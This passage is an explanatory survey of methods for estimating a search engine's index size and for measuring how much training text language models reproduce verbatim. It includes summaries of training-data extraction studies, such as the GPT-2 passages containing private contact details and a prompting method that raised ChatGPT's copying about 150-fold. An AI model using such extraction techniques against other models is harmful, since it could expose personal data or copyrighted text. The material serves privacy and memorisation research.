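The program picks a query at random from the pool and sends it. If the query has no usable results, the program picks another. Otherwise it selects one of the results at random. Let M be the number of queries in the pool that have usable results, r the number of results for the chosen query, and d the actual degree of the chosen document. The probability of drawing this pair is 1/M × 1/r, and its weight is

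weight = M × r / d.

The average weight over many draws estimates the number of documents. Multiplying the weight of each possible pair by its probability cancels M and r, leaving 1/d. A document of degree d belongs to d pairs, so it again contributes exactly 1 to the expected weight. The calculation for the original example, in which the search engine shows every match, is as follows.

| Pair | Probability | Weight | Product |
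|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1, document 1 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 |
| Query 1, document 2 | 1/8 | 8 | 1 |
| Query 2, document 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Query 3, document 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Query 4, document 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | | 3 |

The 2006 estimator averages the weights of all the documents that a query returns, instead of picking one of them. For query 1, the average of 8/3 and 8 is 5.3, the same figure as before. The new part of the 2007 method is how it obtains M and d.

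To estimate M, the program sends some random queries from the pool and notes what share of them have usable results. In the researchers' later experiments, about half did, and it took only a few hundred queries to measure this share.

The actual degree d is harder to find. Suppose a page contains 200 queries from the pool, its predicted degree, and the search engine returns it for 50 of them, its actual degree. Sending all 200 would give d exactly, but that is far too many queries to send for every page in a sample. Instead, the program picks queries at random from the 200 and sends them until one returns the page. This takes four attempts on average, because a quarter of the queries return the page. Dividing the number of attempts by the predicted degree therefore gives 4/200 = 1/50 on average, which is exactly 1/d. The program always finds a query that works eventually, because the page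 entered the sample through at least one query that returns it.

A single result can be well off, since the program may succeed on the first attempt, which gives 1/200, or need ten, which gives 1/20. These errors average out over many pages, but the error in the predicted degree does not. The program would introduce a new bias if it instead tested a fixed number of queries, estimated the actual degree from the share that succeeded, and took the reciprocal of that estimate, because the average of an estimate's reciprocal generally differs from the reciprocal of its average.

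In 2007 Bar-Yossef and Gurevich discarded overflowing queries so that highly ranked pages would gain no advantage. But in the version of the example with one result per query, discarding query 1 makes document 2 unreachable, and the estimate drops to 2. By 2010 they had found the rule unnecessary. If a page's degree includes only the queries that actually return it, a highly ranked page has a higher degree and counts for less each time it appears, so the weights already remove its advantage.

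To reduce the number of extra queries, Bar-Yossef and Gurevich also developed a version for estimating shares, such as the proportion of pages about sport. It uses predicted degrees for both the sports pages and the total, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. A bias remains if the search engine returns sports pages for an unusually large or small share of the queries they contain. Estimating the number of pages still requires the version with the extra queries, at least once.

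### The test on 2.4 million pages

Bar-Yossef and Gurevich compared the estimators on their own search engine, where they knew the right answer. They built a pool of 43 million four-word phrases from every fifth page of the engine's 2.4 million, and ran the estimators on the remaining pages. Each estimator could use a million queries. They also varied the number of results shown per query, from 5 to 200, because a lower limit makes more queries overflow.

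With five results per query, the 2006 estimator had a bias of about 75%, compared with 0.01% for the new one. The full version of the paper gives the 2006 estimator's bias in the same test as about 60%, perhaps because the researchers had by then stopped discarding overflowing queries. For the new estimator, the full version gives 0.01% in one place and "below 1%" in another. The second figure is a better guide to what the method can achieve, since even an unbiased estimate based on a million random queries would usually be off by more than 0.01%.

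The new estimators were also much more efficient than rejection sampling. When measuring the share of sports pages, the best of them was up to 375 times as efficient in the 2007 experiments and up to 1,500 times as efficient in the later ones. Part of the gain came from using all the results of a query, as Broder's team had done. This helps mainly with predicted degrees, which need no further queries, because actual degrees require a separate series of queries for every additional page.

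This test is strong evidence that the weights work, because they corrected the bias even though the low limit on results made the predicted degrees very inaccurate. It is weaker evidence about the pool, because the phrases came from the same web directory as the test pages and were in the same language, so they probably fitted those pages much better than they would fit the web.

### What happened on live search engines

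In February 2007 Bar-Yossef and Gurevich tried both estimators on three major search engines, which they did not name. The pool contained 1.75 billion English phrases of three to five words, taken from pages in the Open Directory. Both sets of estimates were far below the sizes reported for these search engines, but the new estimates were up to 74 times as high as those from the researchers' implementation of the 2006 method.

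Overflow could cause so large a difference because each overflowing query matches a great many pages. Few queries overflowed: the researchers had already removed phrases that occurred ten times or more in the directory's pages, and only 3%, 10% and 7% of the queries overflowed on the three search engines. But if 3% of queries match 1,000 pages each and the rest match 10, the 3% account for about three quarters of all matches between queries and pages, and so for a large part of the predicted degrees.

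The new method corrects for this, but its estimates were still much too low. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich say this was mainly because the estimates covered only pages that matched at least one phrase in the pool. An English phrase will not usually match a page in Japanese, a photograph, or a page with hardly any text. The search engines also withheld some matching pages, for example because they were spam or duplicates.

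When the researchers repeated the experiment on two search engines in July 2009, they used a new pool of queries that searched for terms in web addresses instead of the text of pages, using a command the engines offered. Nearly every page, including images and many pages in other languages, has a searchable term in its address. The pool had 2.37 billion queries. About 1.11 billion were all the possible strings of five to nine digits, and another 1.25 billion were pairs of common words.

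The 2006 estimator gave estimates 3.8 times lower than the new one on the first search engine and 3.5 times lower on the second. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich warned that even their own figures might be too low, because the pool could miss an address made up entirely of non-English terms.

They also switched off the filters that hide duplicates and multiple pages from the same website. With the filters on, as they are for ordinary users, about half the pages disappeared. An estimate of an index's size can therefore double if it includes the pages these filters hide.

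### Documents that no query reaches

A document that no query in the pool returns has degree zero. It never enters a sample, so neither weighting nor sending more queries from the same pool can correct for its absence. When Bar-Yossef and Gurevich call their estimator unbiased, they mean unbiased for the documents that the pool covers. The result is a lower bound for the whole index, apart from random error and any changes to the index during the experiment.

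Choosing a pool with better coverage is difficult because of overflow. Common words appear in almost every page, but as queries they match more pages than the search engine will return. Long phrases rarely overflow, but many pages contain none of the phrases in the pool. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich recommend a very large number of rare queries, each with a few matches, which together reach most of the index. The 2009 pool followed this advice, but it needed more than two billion queries and still had no guarantee of covering everything.

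It is also difficult to measure how much a pool has missed. A researcher could draw random documents from the index and count how many match the pool, but documents drawn using the pool's own queries will all match. The formula with two uncorrelated pools does include documents that match neither, but only by assuming that matching one pool has no bearing on matching the other. Photographs and pages with little text are likely to be missing from both, in which case the formula undercounts them. Bar-Yossef and Gurevich left open in 2010 both how to build a pool with high coverage and how to measure the coverage of an existing one.

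Later researchers tried to reduce the number of queries and the dependence on a pool. In *Mining a search engine's corpus* (2011), Zhang, Zhang and Das worked on sampling documents and estimating totals directly, using few queries. In their next paper, *Mining a search engine's corpus without a query pool* (2013), they tried to do without the pool. Without a fixed pool, a researcher can use new words as they appear in the results, which can bring in documents that a poorly chosen pool would miss. But a document must still appear in the results of some query the researcher tries, and a page with no text may not appear for any.

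## What comes out when a language model is given random prompts?

A language model's response to a random prompt doesn't show which parts, if any, are copied, so researchers have to compare it with the training text or, if the developer keeps that secret, with a large collection of web pages.

### 604 passages from GPT-2

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, tried this on GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages. They generated three sets of 200,000 256-token samples. For the first set they used an empty prompt, which held only a marker for the start of a text. The results were repetitive, and several hundred were copies of the user guidelines of Vaughn Live, a streaming site.

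For the second set, they made the model choose its first 20 tokens more randomly, to get more varied openings. The extra randomness faded over those 20 tokens, so if the model produced the beginning of a memorised passage, it could still continue it. For the third set, they used prompts of 5 to 10 tokens from web pages they had collected separately from GPT-2's training text.

The researchers could not check 600,000 samples by hand, so they ranked each set by six measures of how likely a sample was to be memorised. One measure favoured text that GPT-2 could predict easily but that a file-compression program could not shrink much. This lowered the rank of samples that were predictable only because they were repetitive. The researchers searched Google for 100 samples from the top 1,000 in each of the 18 rankings, and OpenAI checked all 1,800 against the training text.

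The researchers confirmed 604 distinct memorised passages. The web snippets yielded 273 of them, the empty prompt 191 and the more random openings 140. The most common kinds were news (109), log files and error reports (79), and licences, terms of use and copyright notices (54). Sixteen of the passages contained private individuals' contact details.

Of the candidates, 604 (a third) were memorised. This fraction does not measure how often GPT-2 emits memorised text, because the researchers had picked the samples that looked most suspicious. The count is also a poor guide to how much GPT-2 had memorised, since they examined only 0.3% of the generated samples.

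The recovered passages made up a tiny share of the training text, but the usual figure of 0.00001% looks too low. That share of 40 gigabytes is about 4,000 characters, or seven characters per passage. If the passages averaged 200 characters, the share would be about 0.0003%.

### Five-token prompts and a billion tokens of output

Nasr and colleagues also used short random prompts but automated the checking. They downloaded 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and drew random blocks of five consecutive tokens from it. They gave each block to a model as a prompt, stored what the model generated, and repeated this until they had a billion tokens of output. A program then searched the training text for every 50-gram in the output.

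Nasr's team counted an output as copied if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched the training text exactly, and excluded matches with little content, such as repeated spaces or lists of numbers. The 50-token minimum matters because a model can produce shorter matches by prediction alone, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues showed in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026).

A five-token prompt reveals very little of a 50-token passage, so the model has to supply nearly all of it. However, many of the prompts also occur in the training text, because several of the collections that developers train on include Wikipedia.

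The search is the hard part. A billion tokens of output contain hundreds of millions of 50-grams, and reading through terabytes of text for each one would take far too long. Nasr and colleagues used a suffix array, which works rather like a dictionary. A suffix is everything from some position in a text to its end, and a suffix array lists the starting positions of all the suffixes in alphabetical order. For the word "banana", the order is

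a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana.

Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of one of the text's suffixes. To find "nan", a program compares it with the third entry, "anana". Because "nan" comes later in the alphabet, the program next checks the middle of the remaining entries, "na". "nan" comes after that too, which leaves only the last entry, "nana". This begins with "nan", so the string is in the text. Each comparison halves the part of the list still to be searched, so doubling the length of the text adds only one comparison. A text of a trillion tokens needs about 40.

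Suffix arrays take up a lot of storage. Nasr and colleagues could search the actual training text of nine models, but the developers of nine others had not released theirs. For these, they combined four large public collections of training text into a 9-terabyte substitute. Its suffix array took up 45 terabytes, so they had to split the array into 32 parts and load them into memory one at a time. Building the array and running all the paper's searches took three weeks on a computer with 176 processor cores.

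The program undercounts because it cannot recognise copied text that is missing from the substitute. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs of one chat model, they found 150 on the web, while the program had found only 70.

### Emission rates and distinct passages

All the models copied some text. The table gives the results for four of them, with the number of weights in billions after each name.

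| Model | Emission rate | Distinct 50-grams copied |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama 7B | 1.438% | 2,899,995 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.789% | 2,934,762 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.236% | 444,948 |
| GPT-Neo 6B | 0.220% | 591,475 |

The percentages are shares of the output, not of the training text. At GPT-Neo 6B's rate, about 2.2 million of the billion tokens it generated were in copied runs. Its training text, a public collection called The Pile, is 400 gigabytes, or roughly 100 billion tokens. The 591,475 distinct 50-grams are about 0.0006% of that.

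The two measures can rank models differently. The smaller GPT-Neo copied slightly more often than the larger one, but the larger one produced a third more distinct 50-grams from the same training text. RedPajama 7B's emission rate was nearly twice LLaMA 65B's, yet LLaMA produced slightly more distinct 50-grams. LLaMA's true figures are probably higher, because Nasr and colleagues had to use the substitute collection for it.

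That collection also makes it harder to compare models whose training text is secret. Mistral 7B had an emission rate of 0.515%, while Falcon 7B, a model of the same size, had a rate of 0.069%. Mistral may have memorised more, or its training text may overlap more with the collection. Nasr and colleagues thought the gap was too large to be explained by overlap alone.

Within a model family, models with more weights usually copied more by both measures. One version of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model copied more than the ordinary version even though duplicate documents had been removed from its training text. Its emission rate was 0.578%, against 0.453% for the ordinary version, and it produced about 3% more distinct 50-grams.

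GPT-2, which was also among the models, produced 165,628 distinct 50-grams. This count can't be compared directly with the 604 passages of 2020 because the units differ. A 256-token sample copied from beginning to end contains 207 overlapping 50-grams, so the 604 passages could have contained up to 125,000. The real number was probably well below that, since many samples were only partly copied. The new procedure found more text, but perhaps not hundreds of times more.

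### What chat training changes

The models in the table just continue the text they receive. Chatbot developers train their models further to answer requests helpfully and to refuse some. The software also puts markers around each message, so the model begins a reply instead of continuing the user's sentence. Random prompts work much less well on these models.

Nasr and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but not to hold conversations. They asked the chat model to write out five random tokens and then continue. Of the 50 million tokens it generated, 0.02% were in copied runs. The instruct model's emission rate was at least 0.85%, more than 40 times as high. Even OPT 1.3B, a small Meta model that copied less than any other model without chat training, had a rate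 of 0.031%.

Another way of prompting raised the chat model's emission rate about 150-fold, so its low rate under random prompts does not show that it memorised almost nothing.

The researchers then tested the chat model on the 1,000 longest of the passages it must have memorised. They gave it each passage without the last 50 tokens and checked whether it produced them. It did so exactly for only 3.5% of the passages and came close for another 4%. The instruction-tuned relative completed 75% when given the same openings.

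The most likely explanation is that both models had memorised these passages in their initial training, and that chat training changed how the model responded without erasing them. The 75% is not an estimate of how much either model had memorised, because the test used only the longest passages that had already come out. It does show that a chat model can fail the standard test for discoverable memorisation on text it has memorised. Similarly, a search engine's filters can hide pages that are still in the index.

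### Ordinary requests to chatbots

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) used requests that people might actually make, rather than random tokens. Examples include requests for a travel blog post about Rwanda and a tutorial on setting up a web server. They sent 3,696 prompts, covering 15 tasks, to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and compared the output with 10 terabytes of web text.

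Between 7% and 15% of the output matched this text, depending on the model. This is far above the 0.02% for random tokens, mostly because the standard was looser. Aerni and colleagues counted any match of at least 50 characters, which is short enough to be a stock phrase, whereas the threshold for random tokens was 50 tokens, or about 150 to 200 characters. Only about 2.5% of the outputs contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000.

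Explanatory writing generally overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative writing. The encyclopaedia articles that models wrote on request had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half of the stories written for a fiction forum's prompts had none. The researchers also examined about 73,000 logged conversations between real users and older chatbots, and found similar rates of overlap.

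Some of this overlap does not come from memorisation. When the researchers asked for news articles about real events, the overlap was almost twice as high for events the models could have read about in training as for later events. More than half of the overlap would probably have appeared anyway, because news articles share many phrases. People given the same tasks mostly copied less than the models. The typical human text had no match of 50 characters, although plagiarists raised the average for film reviews above 7%.

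Lawsuits have since produced figures from much larger collections of real conversations. In October 2026 OpenAI told a US court that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or 0.00012%, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). Rijo's *Explaining regurgitation* (2026) notes that this rate is disputed in court. Microsoft found at least 16 words of the plaintiffs' news content in 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot, as Abu-Fadel reported in *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026). That is 0.7%, about 6,000 times OpenAI's figure.

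Much of the difference probably comes from what each company counted as a copy. Both companies are defendants with an interest in low numbers, and both searched for the plaintiffs' work, which is a small part of the models' training text. A chatbot that can search the web may also quote an article it has just opened, which is not memorisation. These figures describe what certain publishers' readers might come across, so they can't be compared with an emission rate measured against the whole training text.

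### Empty prompts and whole sentences

In a later, more controlled comparison, *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) gave the same models five kinds of prompt and searched the models' actual training text for copies of their output. They wanted to separate what a model can reproduce when someone tries to extract training text from what it tends to reproduce when nobody is trying, which they call its propensity.

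The three models tested had no chat training, and their developers have published all the training text. Comma has 7 billion weights and was trained on openly licensed English text. The Danish Foundation Models project made DFM Decoder by training Comma on another 30 billion tokens, two thirds of them from a Danish collection. OLMo 3 32B is a larger, unrelated model trained on about 6 trillion tokens, and the search index for that text takes up 52 terabytes.

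The first kind of prompt was empty except for the marker that opens a document. The second added one common word, such as "The". The third was an everyday sentence from Tatoeba, a collection written by volunteers. The fourth was a sentence that resembled the training text but came from a source the model had not seen, such as a Wikipedia article created after its training. The fifth was the first 50 tokens of a training document. The researchers removed any sentence of the third or fourth kind that occurred word for word in the training text. For OLMo 3, this removed 826 of the 2,000 Tatoeba sentences they had sampled.

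The researchers generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt. The table gives the share of outputs containing a copied run of at least 50 tokens. DFM Decoder has two columns because they compared its output separately with the English and Danish collections.

| Prompt | Comma | DFM Decoder, English | DFM Decoder, Danish | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
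| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| Everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Sentence resembling the training text | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| Opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Everyday sentences led to few copies in every model. With an empty prompt, Comma copied about 20 times as often and OLMo 3 about 50 times as often. In three of the four columns, an empty prompt produced more long copies than the opening of a real training document. The exception was DFM Decoder, which mostly writes Danish when it has no prompt and so produces little English that could be a copy. Prompting it with a single English word more than tripled the rate.

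These percentages are shares of outputs, whereas an emission rate is a share of tokens. If each OLMo 3 output that copied text contained only one 50-token run in its 256 tokens, the 41.4% would correspond to an emission rate of about 8%. That is still several times the highest rate that Nasr and colleagues measured with five-token prompts, though they tested different models.

Much of the output from empty prompts was boilerplate. Barmina and colleagues inspected the 100 longest matching outputs for each model and kind of prompt. For Comma, about half were licences and code, and for OLMo 3, 72 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder reproduced formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century Danish newspapers, such as auction and rental announcements.

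Code accounts for most of OLMo 3's high rate. About 82% of its outputs to the empty prompt looked like code. Among the rest, only 8.7% contained a long copy, compared with 6.3% of the non-code outputs when the prompts were the openings of training documents. With code included, the gap was much larger, at 41.4% against 9.0%.

Boilerplate explains only part of the copying. When the researchers counted only copied runs whose first 50 tokens occurred exactly once in the training text, Comma still copied in 6.6% of outputs from the empty prompt, compared with 5.1% when prompted with the openings of training documents. For OLMo 3, both rates fell to 0.4%. Near-identical documents are common in its training text, so very few of its copied runs were unique.

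Most of the copies in the last row of the table came from documents other than the one the model was given to continue. The models showed discoverable memorisation, continuing the given training document correctly for the next 50 tokens, in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs. A test that checks only for the expected continuation would miss the copies from other documents.

Sampling only one output per prompt also misses many of the prompts that can lead to a long copy. The researchers drew ten outputs for each sentence. Fewer than 1% of the individual outputs contained a long copy, but between 3.3% and 7.2% of the everyday sentences led to one in at least one of the ten.

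Sampling a model with an empty prompt favours the kinds of text it writes by default, so the sample is not neutral. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave several model families minimal prompts without a topic and found that each tended to produce different kinds of text. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Meta's Llama models produced literary text most often, but only 9.1% of the time, while Qwen models frequently wrote multiple-choice questions.

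The opening marker alone can shift the output towards a particular part of the training text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes prompts containing only the markers that chat software puts around messages. Developers introduce these markers in the later stages of training, and many of the outputs were identical or very close to examples from those stages.

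## When does a match show that the text was memorised?

A page that appears in a search engine's results is almost always in its index. Comparing a language model's output with the training text is a less reliable test of memorisation, because it can miss real copies and count text that the model never memorised.

### Copies that the search misses

Nasr and colleagues built their substitute for secret training text from The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma, public collections of 400 to 5,600 gigabytes each. To test how much its size matters, they searched random parts of it for text they had extracted from ChatGPT. A 200-gigabyte part, about 2% of the whole, would have revealed slightly under 20% of the matches. A small part contains so many because models tend to memorise text that occurs many times on the web, and the part often includes at least one of the copies.

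The researchers fitted a curve to these results and estimated that doubling the collection would reveal about 20% more. They concluded that the collection was large enough for nearly tight estimates. But when they searched by hand, they found more than twice as many copies on the web as the program had found in the collection, which casts doubt on that conclusion. The 20% estimate depends on added text resembling the text already there, and a search engine covers many kinds of pages that the collection's four datasets lack. The kind of text also mattered within the collection. RefinedWeb, at about a terabyte, contributed the fewest matches, and nearly everything found in RedPajama was also in one of the other three datasets.

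This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The researchers searching by hand accepted text that appeared nearly word for word on a web page, while the program looked for exact runs of 50 tokens. A passage on the web may also never have been in the training text.

Text missing from the substitute makes it hard to compare models. The measured emission rate is roughly the true rate multiplied by the share of the copied text that the substitute contains. Suppose two models both copy training text in 1% of their output. If the substitute contains 80% of what the first model copies and 40% of what the second copies, their measured rates will be about 0.8% and 0.4%, and generating more output will not close the gap.

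Large differences can still be informative. Mistral 7B's measured rate was more than seven times Falcon 7B's. If coverage alone explained this, the substitute would contain at most 13% of the text Falcon copied, even if it contained everything Mistral copied. That seems unlikely, since the substitute includes RefinedWeb, which is part of Falcon's training text. Mistral therefore probably copied more, but how much more is uncertain. A twofold difference between two models with secret training text would be much weaker evidence.

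### Text that a model can predict

The usual minimum of 50 tokens comes from a test on news articles. Nasr and colleagues compared RedPajama with articles written after it was created and, apart from direct quotations, found no overlaps longer than 25 tokens. They doubled that length to be safe. But the test measured how often journalists repeat existing wording, and a language model might do so more often because it is built to choose probable words.

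A long match also doesn't show memorisation if the text is repetitive. In an informal test, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "green pizza telescope" several times, and the model was very likely to keep repeating them. It could continue for 50 tokens without having memorised anything, so Nasr's team excluded matches with little content.

Cooper's team proposed a more direct check, measuring how often a model reproduces text that it cannot have memorised. They showed why this is needed with a deliberately absurd experiment. They gave the chat version of OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training text, 3,000 passages from Wikipedia articles it had seen in training and asked it to repeat each one. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly, but it also repeated 70.6% of passages from articles newer than its training text. It only had to copy the prompt, so the first figure is not evidence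 that it had memorised most of Wikipedia.

The newer passages are matched controls, which means they are the same kind of text as the training passages but are known not to be in the training data. The researchers choose both sets in the same way and test them with the same prompts and decoding rule. If a model reproduces both equally often, its success with the training passages is not evidence that it memorised them.

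### How the conformal test works

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues used the version of OLMo 2 32B without chat training. They drew 5,000 passages at random from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training text ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and computed the probability that it would generate the next 10 or the next 50 tokens.

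They then had to decide how high a probability must be to count as evidence of memorisation. They used a conformal test, which sets the threshold by ranking the controls. The researcher first chooses an acceptable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. With N controls, the threshold is the Kth-highest control score, where

K = false-positive rate × (N + 1), rounded down.

For 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so a training passage counts as memorised only if its probability is higher than the fifth-highest probability among the controls.

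If one more passage were drawn from the 2024 entries and ranked among the 5,000 controls, it would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places, so its chance of being among the top five would be 5/5,001, or just under 0.1%. The test therefore keeps to the chosen rate however the probabilities are distributed, provided that an unmemorised training passage would score like a control. The strictest possible rate with 5,000 controls is 1/5,001, or 0.02%, so a stricter test would need more controls.

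The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. If the chosen rate is 0.1%, the true rate will be between about 0.03% and 0.20% for 95% of these sets.

The calibrated memorisation rate is the share of training passages above the threshold minus the false-positive rate. If 3% of training passages exceed a threshold set to give a 0.1% false-positive rate, the calibrated rate is 2.9%. This is a lower bound on what the model has memorised, because a model can memorise a passage and still assign it a low probability after the prompt used.

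### The results for 10 and 50 tokens

With greedy decoding, the model either produces the exact ending or does not, so there is no threshold to choose. The table compares the results for the two lengths.

| Length of ending | Training passages reproduced | False-positive rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 5.70 points |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 0.70 points |

At 10 tokens, the match rate is 7.54% for training passages, and the false-positive rate is about a quarter of that. A study without controls would have attributed all of these matches to memorisation. Shorter endings are even less informative, since the model correctly predicted a single next token for 65% of training passages and 58% of controls.

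The false-positive rates in the table are the lowest that the controls can guarantee, so they are slightly higher than the observed rates. For example, the model reproduced one of the 5,000 control endings of 50 tokens, or 0.02%, which the test counts as 2 in 5,001.

Longer endings separate memorisation from prediction because small differences in the probability of each token multiply. Suppose a model gives each token of a memorised passage a probability of 0.99, and each token of a predictable one a probability of 0.9. It will produce 10 tokens of the memorised passage in 90% of attempts and 10 tokens of the predictable one in 35%. For 50 tokens, the figures are 60% and 0.5%. The ratio between the two rates therefore grows from less than three at 10 tokens to more than a hundred at 50.

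The 50-token rule worked well in this test. The one control that the model reproduced contained text from before the training cutoff, so it was not a false positive. With a sample of 5,000, however, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.06%, a twelfth of the 0.74% measured for training passages.

The result does not carry over exactly to random prompts. Cooper and colleagues gave the model 50 tokens of real context and looked for one particular ending. Random prompts give the model much less context, which makes accidental matches less likely. But the researchers search for each output in the entire training text, so a predictable run of words has billions of places to match. A closer control would search for the same outputs in a large body of later text. Aerni and colleagues did a rough version of this when they compared news about earlier and later events, though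 they counted much shorter matches.

The probabilities give a different result from greedy decoding. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the probability threshold for 10-token endings was 0.95, because the model was nearly certain of some of the controls. For 50-token endings, it was about one in 110,000. The calibrated rate was 1.06% for the shorter endings and 2.64% for the longer ones. The longer endings were much harder to reproduce, but they provided evidence of memorisation for more than twice as many passages.

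Matched controls also help to explain why larger models copy more, since some of the increase could come from being better at predicting text in general. Cooper's team tested three sizes of OLMo 2 with 50-token endings, this time drawing each token from the model's full range of possibilities. At a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the calibrated rates were 2.74% for the model with 7 billion weights, 3.68% for 13 billion and 3.70% for 32 billion. The difference between the two larger models could easily be chance. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the calibrated rates were 15.78%, 19.82% and 23.22%, so the largest model appeared to have memorised the most.

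### When the controls are wrong

A Wikipedia entry from 2024 can contain older text that the model saw in training. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000 controls, 10 of which had some of the highest scores. The test sets its threshold from the highest control scores, and at the strictest level from the single highest, so a few contaminated controls can have a large effect. Removing the 12 passages raised the calibrated rate at the strictest level from 0.44% to 3.06%.

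Novels have the same problem. In a separate test on whole books, one novel published in 2025 quoted Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", and the researchers had to remove the quotations.

Contamination makes the test too cautious, but controls that are harder to predict than the training passages make it too lenient, because they set the threshold too low. Wikipedia entries from after the cutoff may well be harder to predict. A model that has read about a footballer on many websites may predict which clubs he played for without having memorised the sentence in his Wikipedia entry. It won't have read about a player who became known in 2024. Some of the calibrated rate could therefore reflect knowledge of facts instead of memorised wording. This should matter less for 50-token endings, where the model must also get the exact wording right.

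### Completing text that was removed from training

A stronger way to test whether a model has memorised a passage is to train it again without that passage. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained each one on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, gave it the first 25 tokens of every document, and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token passages from the training text and trained a new model from scratch.

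The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. Liu and colleagues concluded that a model can complete a passage without having seen that exact passage in training. If so, a successful completion does not prove that the text was in the training data.

Many of the surviving passages came from pages built on a template. One genealogy website asks the same questions about the origins and coat of arms of every family. Deleting the page about the Irish McSweeneys leaves the pages about other families, so the new model can fill in the rest when the prompt supplies the name McSweeney. Liu and colleagues searched the training text for near-copies of a few randomly chosen surviving passages and found them in every case. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with 1,000 deleted passages and a model of about a billion weights. The memorised text it describes also includes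 licences and other boilerplate.

Liu's team then used a much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of training text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the passages. This removed about 31% of the training text, and the share of passages that the new model could complete fell to about 1%. The passages it could still complete were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

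Cooper and colleagues object that a near-copy of a training passage should count as part of the training text, because the model was trained on its content. On this view, a model that completes the McSweeney page has memorised the template, so the experiment is not a counterexample to using extraction as evidence. They also argue that this evidence depends on how the model was prompted and which controls the researchers used, so a failure in one experiment does not discredit the others.

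The results of the stricter filter support this reply. Nearly all the completions disappeared once most of the near-copies were removed, and matched controls of the same kind should catch the simple patterns that remained. Liu and colleagues themselves found only near-copies and recognisable patterns among the surviving passages. They disagree with Cooper's team mainly about what it means for a passage to be in the training text.

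That definition still affects the memorised total. A model that has learned the genealogy template could produce thousands of different 50-grams, one set for each surname, that all match real pages. An exact search would count each one as a separate memorised passage, although the model has learned a single template and can copy the names from its prompts.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed that exact searches can also miss memorised text. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and produced up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, in some of which they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. After further training on such versions, even a model with only half a billion weights could reproduce one of the original texts word for word. A search for 50-grams would have found nothing, because no long run of the original appeared in that extra training text. However, the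 researchers built these versions deliberately and did not find the same effect with natural text.

### Copies with a few changed words

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. If a model reproduces a 99-token training passage but gets the 50th token wrong, the output contains two correct runs of 49 tokens. A program that looks for runs of 50 finds no match, although almost any reader would call the output a copy. Lemley and Cooper point out that such near-verbatim text can infringe copyright.

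Researchers often allow for small changes by setting a maximum edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one passage into the other. When Nasr's team tested passages extracted from ChatGPT, a limit of five tokens roughly doubled the share that the chat model could complete and raised the share for a related instruction-tuned model from 75% to 84%. With the same limit, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that Cooper's team could extract from Llama 3.1 70B within 100,000 attempts rose from 12.3% to 18.7%.

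The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the limit. Two studies that test the same passages with different limits can produce different estimates of how much a model has memorised.

Near-copies are also much harder to search for. A suffix array finds exact strings but cannot directly find everything that resembles them, so Nasr and colleagues counted only exact matches in their large searches. The probability of a near-copy is difficult to compute too, because there are so many possible variants. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to replace exactly five tokens in a 50-token passage. Cooper's team used a method that finds the more probable variants and adds up their probabilities, which gives a lower bound on the total.

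A looser limit also makes accidental matches more likely, because every variant that counts as a match adds to the probability of success for control text as well as for training passages. The researchers therefore set a separate threshold for near-verbatim copies by applying the same limit to the control text.

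## Can the total be projected from the passages already seen?

Matching a model's output against its training text shows how many distinct passages the model has copied so far. Researchers also want to know how many it would copy if they kept prompting it indefinitely. Nasr and colleagues tried to estimate this total with methods ecologists use to work out how many species they have not yet seen.

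### Why a short run misleads

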